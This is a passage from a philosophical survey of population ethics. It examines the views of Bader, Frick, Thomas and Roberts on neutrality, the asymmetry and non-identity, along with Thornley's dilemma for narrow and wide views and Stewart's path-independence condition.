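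On Bader's view, benefits to others can remove an objection to creating someone, but they never give a moral reason to do it. This is hard to accept in Ross's case (Case 8), where Adam could live alone at 10 or live with Eve, both at 20. Unlike Meacham's theory, Bader's never requires Adam to live alone, but it still permits leaving him at 10 when he could be at 20 and nobody would lose.

For groups, Bader imagines shortening all the new lives by the same proportion. If one twin would be very miserable and the other only moderately happy, shortening both lives would make them better overall, so creating the twins is wrong. If the happy twin's life is good enough to outweigh the other's misery, creating them is permissible. In Case 6, a person at 500 therefore offsets a person at −5, which Meacham's rule does not allow. This makes it much easier to explain why it is permissible for humanity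 to continue, since any large future population will include some miserable people. But nothing compensates the person at −5, and other people's happiness can justify creating someone who will suffer, even though happiness is supposed to give no reason to create anyone.

The theory also lets probable happiness offset a risk of misery. The agent asks whether shortening a life would raise its expected value, so a small chance of a terrible life need not make having a child wrong.

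### Choosing between populations of different sizes

If two populations are incomparable and neither violates the constraint, it seems that we may choose either. That would always allow a huge population of barely good lives. Bader developed a further rule in unpublished work. The account here comes from Nebel's thesis, *Incommensurability in Population Ethics* (2015), which presents the rule in simplified form.

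The rule uses a relation called dominance, which compares a smaller population with every group of the same size within a larger one. The smaller population dominates if it is at least as good as every such group and better than some. The larger one dominates if every such group is at least as good as the smaller population and some are better.

The agent first sets aside the smallest available population, which she may choose unless another of the same size is better. She may choose a larger population only if no other population above the minimum size dominates it. The rule never requires her to choose the smallest population over a larger one, or a larger one over the smallest.

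Take the populations in Case 4, ten people at 100 and 1,001 people at 1.

| Options available | Permissible choices |
|---|---|
| Ten at 100; 1,001 at 1 | either |
| Nobody; ten at 100; 1,001 at 1 | nobody or ten at 100 |

With only two options, the excellent population of ten is the smaller one, so the rule doesn't rank the two. If creating nobody is also possible, both populations count as larger options. Any ten people from the huge population have a total of 10, far below the excellent population's 1,000, so the excellent population dominates and choosing the huge one becomes wrong.

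On Meacham's view, what is permissible also depends on which options are available, but he could explain the change by pointing to someone who would have been better off in the added option. Here the added option is an empty world, so there is no such person. It is hard to see why adding it should make creating the huge population wrong when the possibility of ten wonderful lives did not.

### Losses that new lives cancel

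Broome's greediness objection applies to any view on which adding people produces incomparability. Rabinowicz sets it out with an example like this one (Case 10):

| | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 4 | Ω |
| After | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Eve loses 1, which is bad, and Cain's existence is supposed to be neutral. Broome thinks that a bad thing and a neutral thing together should be bad. Yet the two outcomes are incomparable, so adding Cain keeps Eve's loss from making the outcome worse. In a larger version, Adam falls from 30 to 3 and Eve from 40 to 3 while a hundred new people come into existence at 3, and the result is still not worse. Broome makes the same point about global warming, which will kill many people but also change how many are born. He finds it incredible that the change in births might keep global warming from being bad overall.

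Rabinowicz replies that "neutral" has two meanings. Adding Cain may be neutral in the sense that, by itself, it makes the world neither better nor worse, but this does not mean we can ignore it when other things change too. He also points out that Broome's own theory, on which the neutral level of well-being is vague, lets new lives obscure losses in much the same way.

This shows that greedy neutrality is consistent, but Bader's version is unusually greedy because adding a single person makes outcomes incomparable, however much everyone else loses. If Adam and Eve fell from 30 and 40 to 3 each and Cain were added at 3, the outcome would still not be worse. The shortening constraint could forbid causing it, because Adam and Eve lose 64 in total and Cain has only 3. But if a hundred people were added at 3, their total of 300 would outweigh the loss of 64, and the constraint would no longer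 apply. The losses therefore stop counting against the act once enough happy people are added, which is not what people who feel neutral about creating happy people expect.

Nebel gives a more extreme case. Suppose one option is ten billion excellent lives. In the other, the same ten billion people and 90 billion more suffer agony for fifty years, and a vast number of others have lives barely worth living. The excellent population is the smaller one, so the choice rule does not rule out the second option. If there are enough barely good lives, their happiness outweighs the misery, so the shortening constraint does not rule it out either. On Bader's view, it is therefore permissible to ruin ten billion excellent lives.

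Bader could add a separate prohibition on using people merely as a means to a larger population. But Nebel imagines an agent who does not care how many people exist and picks the second option because she sees no reason against it. She still seems to act wrongly, even though she is not using anyone as a means. Bader could also accept the verdict, though it is much worse than permitting the huge population in Case 4.

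### The ancient Egyptians

Nebel's other objection concerns someone who can have no children, two children or three children (Case 11). Each child would have a wellbeing level of 10, and the choice affects nobody else. Everyone else who ever lives is also at 10, except the ancient Egyptians, who were either all at 9 or all at 11.

Having no children gives the smallest population, so it is permissible. To compare three children with two, we remove one person at a time from the larger population. If the Egyptians were at 9, removing one of them leaves a group that is 1 better than the population with two children, and removing anyone else leaves a group that is equally good. The population with three children therefore dominates the population with two, so it is wrong to have exactly two. If the Egyptians were at 11, removing one of them leaves a group that is 1 worse, so it is wrong to have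 three.

A parent would therefore need to study Egyptology before deciding whether to have a third child. Nebel calls this absurd, especially since Bader holds that neither choice makes the world better than the other.

On one reply, which Nebel finds in Bader's work, the agent may first decide how many people there should be and then look for the best population of that size. She may then have two or three children, provided she has the number in mind. But someone who just wants children would still have to take the Egyptians into account. The reply also weakens the treatment of Case 4, since an agent could permissibly choose the huge population just by deciding that there should be as many people as possible.

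A better reply is to ignore people whose well-being is the same whatever we do. Then only the children count, and neither two children at 10 nor three at 10 dominates the other, so any number is permissible. Nebel argues that Bader would then do better to become an average utilitarian, who ranks populations by their average well-being. If we count only affected people, the average is the same with two children as with three. Having no children leaves no one to average, so that option is incomparable with the others. This gives the right answer without the equal-numbers condition or the dominance rule. The average view also condemns the agony in Nebel's other case.

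Average utilitarianism notoriously implies that adding people with welfare −9 to a world with one person at −10 is an improvement, because it raises the average. Nebel thinks Bader need not worry about this, because the shortening constraint would forbid creating these people.

Even with the constraint, the view can favour having a child when this is worse for the parent and better for nobody. Suppose a woman at 4 could have a child at 6, which would reduce her own well-being to 3. The average would rise from 4 to 4.5, so the view favours having the child. Nebel responds that people may give their own interests extra weight, so she need not do it. She is then free to decline, but the child's happiness still counts in favour of creating the child, which is what conditional goodness was meant to rule out. Bader can therefore ignore the Egyptians without adopting averages, but he would still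 have to answer the case of the ten billion ruined lives.

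## Other theories and a dilemma for all of them

### Reasons with a condition inside them

Frick agrees with Bader that a person's well-being matters only on condition that she exists, but he applies the condition to our reasons rather than to what is good. He models his view on promises. We have a reason not to make a promise we know we could not keep, but being able to keep a promise is no reason to make it. Making a promise brings a moral standard into force, and we have reasons to avoid violating such standards, but none to bring one into force just so that we can meet it. A person's well-being is also a standard, and it applies only to outcomes in which she exists.

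His basic rule is that we have a reason to ensure that, if we create a new person, her life is at least worth living. The reason covers the whole conditional, so we can comply either by giving her a life worth living or by not creating her. If the reason arose only once she existed, it would come too late to count against creating her. Nobody can give the child at −5 in Case 2 a life worth living, so the only way to comply is not to create that child. A couple who could have the child at 5 comply whether or not they have it.

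Frick concedes that this idea of a standard is already asymmetric, so proving the asymmetry from it alone would beg the question. He therefore argues separately that happiness gives no reason to create anyone.

A further rule covers Case 1. If the couple are going to have a particular child, they have a reason to give her a life at 10 rather than 5, though still no reason to have her. This rule compares lives of the same person, so it doesn't apply to the girl in Case 3. Frick therefore adds a Selection Requirement for that case, which favours the better-off of two possible people and makes his view wide. This requirement is harder to motivate than the rest of his view, because the child at 5 has a life that meets her own standard, and if the child at 10 is never born, she has no standard that could go unmet.

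### From pairs of options to menus and risks

Thomas starts his theory with choices between two certain outcomes, then extends the verdicts to choices with more options and to choices involving risk. The theory has four versions, because he leaves open whether it is narrow or wide and whether it is hard or soft. On the soft versions, unlike the hard ones, the well-being of new people can justify a loss to existing people.

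He finds the narrow, soft version the most natural in theory. To compare X with Y, it first calculates how much better off the people who exist in both are in X. It then adds the difference in total well-being for people who exist in only one outcome and have bad lives. Finally, it lets the difference in total well-being for people who exist in only one outcome and have good lives offset the result. Offsetting can weaken or eliminate a reason, but it can't reverse or create one.

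In Case 6, the life at −5 gives a reason of strength 5 against creating the pair, and the life at 5 exactly offsets it. Creating the pair is therefore permissible, but it would not be required even if the happy person were at 500. In Case 3, the girl is at 10 either way and neither child would have a bad life, so there is nothing to offset and she may have either child. The wide versions treat the two possible children as if they were one child who could have 5 or 10, which gives her a reason of strength 5 to wait.

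With three or more options, pairwise reasons can run in a circle:

| Case 12 | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100 | Ω | Ω |
| Equal | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Unequal | 95 | 125 | 125 |

On the narrow, hard version, we ought to choose Equal over Alone (strength 5), Unequal over Equal (strength 30) and Alone over Unequal (strength 5). Thomas borrows the beatpath rule from voting theory. A chain of required steps is as strong as its weakest step. One option defeats another if the strongest chain leading to it from the other is stronger than any chain leading back. An option is permissible if nothing defeats it. Unequal defeats Equal, because the direct step has strength 30 and the only chain back, through Alone, has strength 5. Between any other two options, the chains have strength 5 in both directions, so Alone and Unequal are permissible.

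The rule always permits at least one option on a finite menu, and it requires any option that wins every pairwise choice. This corrects the verdict in Case 8, where Meacham's rule required Adam to live alone at 10. Here the rule requires the option with Adam and Eve both at 20, because the reason to choose it has strength 10 against Adam living alone and 140 against the option that puts him at −200.

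Thomas assumes three principles about risky choices. First, two choices should be treated alike if they offer each person the same prospects. Second, they should also be treated alike if, however chance turns out, the same number of people face each set of possible levels. Third, multiplying the number of people affected in each way by the same factor makes no difference. He proves that these principles, together with the verdicts in choices without risk, determine the right verdict in every risky choice. In practice, this means replacing totals with expected totals.

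Suppose Eve would have 100 if a coin landed heads or tails, and −1 if it landed on its edge. Minimizing expected harm forbids creating her, because the tiny chance of −1 is the only possible harm. On Thomas's theory, the probable good life offsets that chance, so creating her is permissible.

The principles also require treating a child with two chances in three of a life at 10 and one in three of a life at −1 the same way as a group of three people, two at 10 and one at −1. Anyone who permits creating the child must therefore permit creating the group, even though one of its members is certain to suffer. Narrow views have an awkward implication when an agent can either create Eve at 1 if a coin lands heads or create her at 10 if it lands tails. The principles require treating this choice like a non-identity case, so narrow views permit either option, although the second seems better for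 Eve.

### Neutrality with a restriction

Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, defends a restricted form of neutrality, on which adding happy people makes a world neither better nor worse, provided no available outcome is better still for any of the people added. In Case 1, if only A (no child) and B (the child at 5) are available, they are equally good. If C (the child at 10) is also available, B is worse than both A and C, so the couple may choose A or C. Broome's contradiction requires A and B to be equally good whatever else is available, and Roberts denies this. Roberts (2017), in *Is a person-affecting solution to the nonidentity problem impossible?*, defends the general idea that a third outcome can affect whether one outcome is worse than another.

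Unlike Bader, she thinks that existing can be better for a person than never existing. A child who would have been happy but is never born suffers a loss, but for her a loss counts against an outcome only if the person exists in that outcome. The miserable child's loss counts because that child exists. In Case 3, whichever child is born would do no better under the other option, so neither option contains a loss that counts, which makes her view narrow.

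Roberts also resists letting one person's happiness make up for another's misery. McMahan imagines settling a distant planet where most people would have good lives and a minority would have miserable ones. Roberts thinks settling it is permissible because each possible settler has a good chance of a good life, but she ranks the resulting world below one where the planet stays empty. With so many settlers, some are certain to be miserable, so she permits an agent to knowingly bring about a worse world.

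### Narrow views: Amy, Bobby or both

The narrow verdict on non-identity now has many defenders besides Roberts, including Joe Horton, Abelard Podgorski, Andreas Mogensen and Jack Spencer. *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (2024), by Elliott Thornley writing as EJT, presents a dilemma meant to challenge both narrow and wide views. Its argument against narrow views uses a case called Expanded Non-Identity. The table shows the harms under Meacham's rule, first with ordinary identity and then with his matching of strangers.

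| Case 13 | Amy | Bobby | Harm without matching | Harm with matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | Ω | 9 | 99 |
| Bobby alone | Ω | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 |

If the first two options are the only ones, narrow views permit either. When Both is available too, they must accept at least one of three verdicts:

- **Amy alone is permissible.** But Both is better for Amy, adds only a good life, and leaves the two perfectly equal.
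- **Both is permissible.** Then an agent may leave Bobby at 10 instead of 100 in order to add a mediocre life, and the same holds however high we make Bobby's level in the second option.
- **Only Bobby alone is permissible.** Then adding Both has made Amy alone wrong, even though Both is itself wrong.

The harm rule without matching gives the third verdict. With only the first two options, Amy and Bobby each have the best life open to them, so neither option does any harm. Adding Both raises the best life open to Amy to 10, so creating her at 1 does 9 units of harm. Choosing Both does 90 units, because Bobby could have had 100.

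With matching, Amy's counterpart in the second option is Bobby. Creating her at 1 does 99 units of harm whether or not Both is available, so it is impermissible either way. In Both, one of the two people is matched with Bobby at 100 and falls 90 units short. Wide views thus avoid this part of the dilemma.

Thornley compares the third verdict with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who chose apple pie over blueberry and then switched to blueberry on hearing that there was also cherry. A defender of narrow views can reply that the comparison is unfair, because adding Both means that Amy could have had a better life, while the cherry pie changes nothing about the apple pie. The child at 5 in Case 1 has the same complaint when a life at 10 becomes available. The couple can answer that complaint by giving the child 10, but giving Amy 10 is wrong, so the agent can answer her complaint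 only by not creating her. This is another backfiring complaint of the kind Campbell discusses.

Thomas's narrow theories offer a better explanation. On the soft version, there is a reason of strength 9 to move from Amy alone to Both and one of strength 80 to move from Both to Bobby alone. The option Both rules out Amy alone because it is a step towards something better, whether or not it is acceptable itself.

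The other promising reply is to accept that Amy alone is permissible. Roberts mentions a looser restriction on which a better outcome matters only if it is morally permissible. Here, that restriction would stop Both from counting against Amy alone, since Bobby's loss makes Both impermissible. But an agent who is about to create Amy alone is not going to give Bobby 100 anyway. Compared with what she is about to do, Both is better for Amy and deprives Bobby of nothing. It would be strange to tell her that she may create Amy at 1 but may not create two people at 10, so Thomas's explanation seems more promising.

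### Wide views: one choice split in two

For wide views, Thornley splits the choice into two successive decisions (Case 14, Two-Shot Non-Identity). An agent first decides whether to create Amy at 1. After that decision is final, she decides whether to create Bobby at 100. Neutrality implies that, taken alone, each decision is permissible either way. But if she creates Amy and declines to create Bobby, the result is the same as choosing Amy over Bobby in a single choice, which wide views forbid.

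He imagines two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy, and pulling the right one prevents Bobby's existence. If a wide view permits pulling one and then the other, it must still forbid pulling both when they are tied together, since the agent then faces a straight choice between Amy and Bobby. It is hard to believe that tying the levers together could make pulling both wrong.

If a wide view forbids the sequence, what a person may do now depends on their past choices. A woman who long ago had a child with welfare 1 must now have a child with welfare 100 if she can, though other people are free to decline. If she once declined to have a child with welfare 100, she may not now have a child with welfare 99, even though that life would be wonderful.

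A rule that considers only the options available at one time must permit the sequence. At the second decision, Amy's welfare is 1 whatever the agent does, and the agent decides only whether Bobby will exist. This is the same choice the agent would face if Amy had always existed, so neutrality permits not creating Bobby. Under Meacham's rule, neither option does any harm, because Amy already exists and is matched with herself. If the levers are tied together so that the agent chooses only once, creating Amy does 99 units of harm.

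One could apply his rule to whole plans at the start. The options are then to create nobody, only Amy (at 1), only Bobby (at 100), or both. Creating only Amy does 99 units of harm and the other plans do none. The agent may therefore plan to create both, but once Amy exists, the rule lets the agent decide not to create Bobby. The agent can thus end up creating only Amy, the forbidden result, without breaking the rule at either moment. Thomas also complains that Meacham's matching is inconsistent over time.

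Some wide views lie between the two. They might condemn the sequence only if the agent foresaw the second choice, or only if she intended all along to decline. In reply to Thornley, Lukas Gloor, who has also written on population ethics, favours an intermediate view of this sort. He thinks that the ethics of having children should rule out disregard for possible people without telling us what is best for them. But Thornley argues that no wide view can avoid both kinds of dependence:

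1. Pulling both levers is wrong when they are tied together.
2. If the rope is irrelevant, pulling both is also wrong when they are separate.
3. So once the agent has pulled the left lever, it is wrong to pull the right one.
4. If past choices are irrelevant, it is wrong to pull the right lever even if she never pulled the left one.
5. Pulling the right lever is declining to create Bobby, so she must create him, which contradicts neutrality.

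Someone could question the third step by holding that the sequence is wrong even though neither act in it is. The agent would then do wrong overall without performing any wrong act, and she would still have to take her past into account to avoid this.

The best reply, I think, would be misplaced if it denied this dependence; a wide view should accept it and explain it.

What someone must do today can depend on what she did years ago, as when she made a promise. Similarly, creating Amy might be permissible only as part of a plan that includes creating Bobby, and the agent would then have to carry out the plan. But a promise is owed to someone. Amy gains nothing if Bobby is created, and if he is never created, there is nobody to whom the agent owed his existence.

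### When a losing option may matter

Both halves of the dilemma depend on facts that seem irrelevant to the choice at hand. For larger menus, we can say exactly which such facts a theory may take into account, using a condition called path independence, which Stewart studies in *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics*. If we divide a menu into two parts, find the permissible options in each, and then choose among those, the condition requires the result to be the same as choosing from the whole menu at once, however we divide it.

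Path independence is equivalent to the combination of two simpler requirements, Property α and Aizerman's Axiom. Under Property α, a permissible option stays permissible when we remove other options. Under Aizerman's Axiom, removing only impermissible options never makes another impermissible option permissible. A theory violates Aizerman's Axiom whenever one impermissible option makes another impermissible, as Both does in Case 13.

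Under the harm rule without matching, for example, the order of comparison then matters. If we first compare Amy alone with Both, only Both is permissible, and when we then compare Both with Bobby alone, only Bobby alone is permissible. If we first compare Both with Bobby alone, only Bobby alone is permissible, and when we then compare it with Amy alone, either is permissible.

The usual answers in Case 1 satisfy path independence. The life at 5 becomes wrong when the life at 10 is available, but the life at 10 is permissible. Path independence is therefore weaker than the independence principle that Meacham rejects, and it allows the menu dependence that neutrality requires.

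It does not leave room for every judgement behind the mere-addition paradox. In Case 5, suppose that Mixed is permissible beside Ten but wrong beside Twenty. Stewart's proof then runs as follows:

1. Mixed is not permissible when all three are available, or by Property α it would be permissible beside Twenty.
2. Suppose Twenty is not permissible either. Then only Ten is.
3. Removing Twenty would then remove only an impermissible option, so by Aizerman's Axiom Mixed could not become permissible. But it is permissible beside Ten.
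4. So Twenty is permissible when all three are available, and by Property α it is permissible beside Ten.

With larger populations and lower welfare levels, this becomes a weak form of the repugnant conclusion, where choosing the enormous population is permissible but not necessarily better.

Meacham avoids it by permitting only Ten when all three options are available, and according to Stewart, Frick does the same. On Frick's account, Mixed is unjust because Twenty is available, even though Twenty is itself impermissible. Stewart objects that if each menu can have its own ranking, any choices will fit some set of rankings, so the theory needs limits on how the rankings may vary. A defender can reply that considering options in stages discards relevant information, because once we set Twenty aside, we no longer see what the worse-off people in Mixed could have had.

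Stewart offers a weaker standard for anyone persuaded by this answer. It keeps Property α but replaces Aizerman's Axiom with the requirement that, if an option is the only permissible one on one menu and is also permissible on another, it is permissible on the combined menu. Frick's choices in Case 5 meet this standard. Meacham's rule fails it in Case 8 by forbidding the option that wins each pairwise choice. Thomas's rule gets that case right, but its hard version fails Property α in Case 12. Any theory must fail Property α when its required choices between pairs of three options form a circle, because any option it permits from the three is impermissible in one of the pairs.

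However, a theory that passes the stricter test may still not be sensible. Adding an empty world in Case 4 has a puzzling effect under Bader's choice rule, but the rule passes the test because the empty world is itself permissible.
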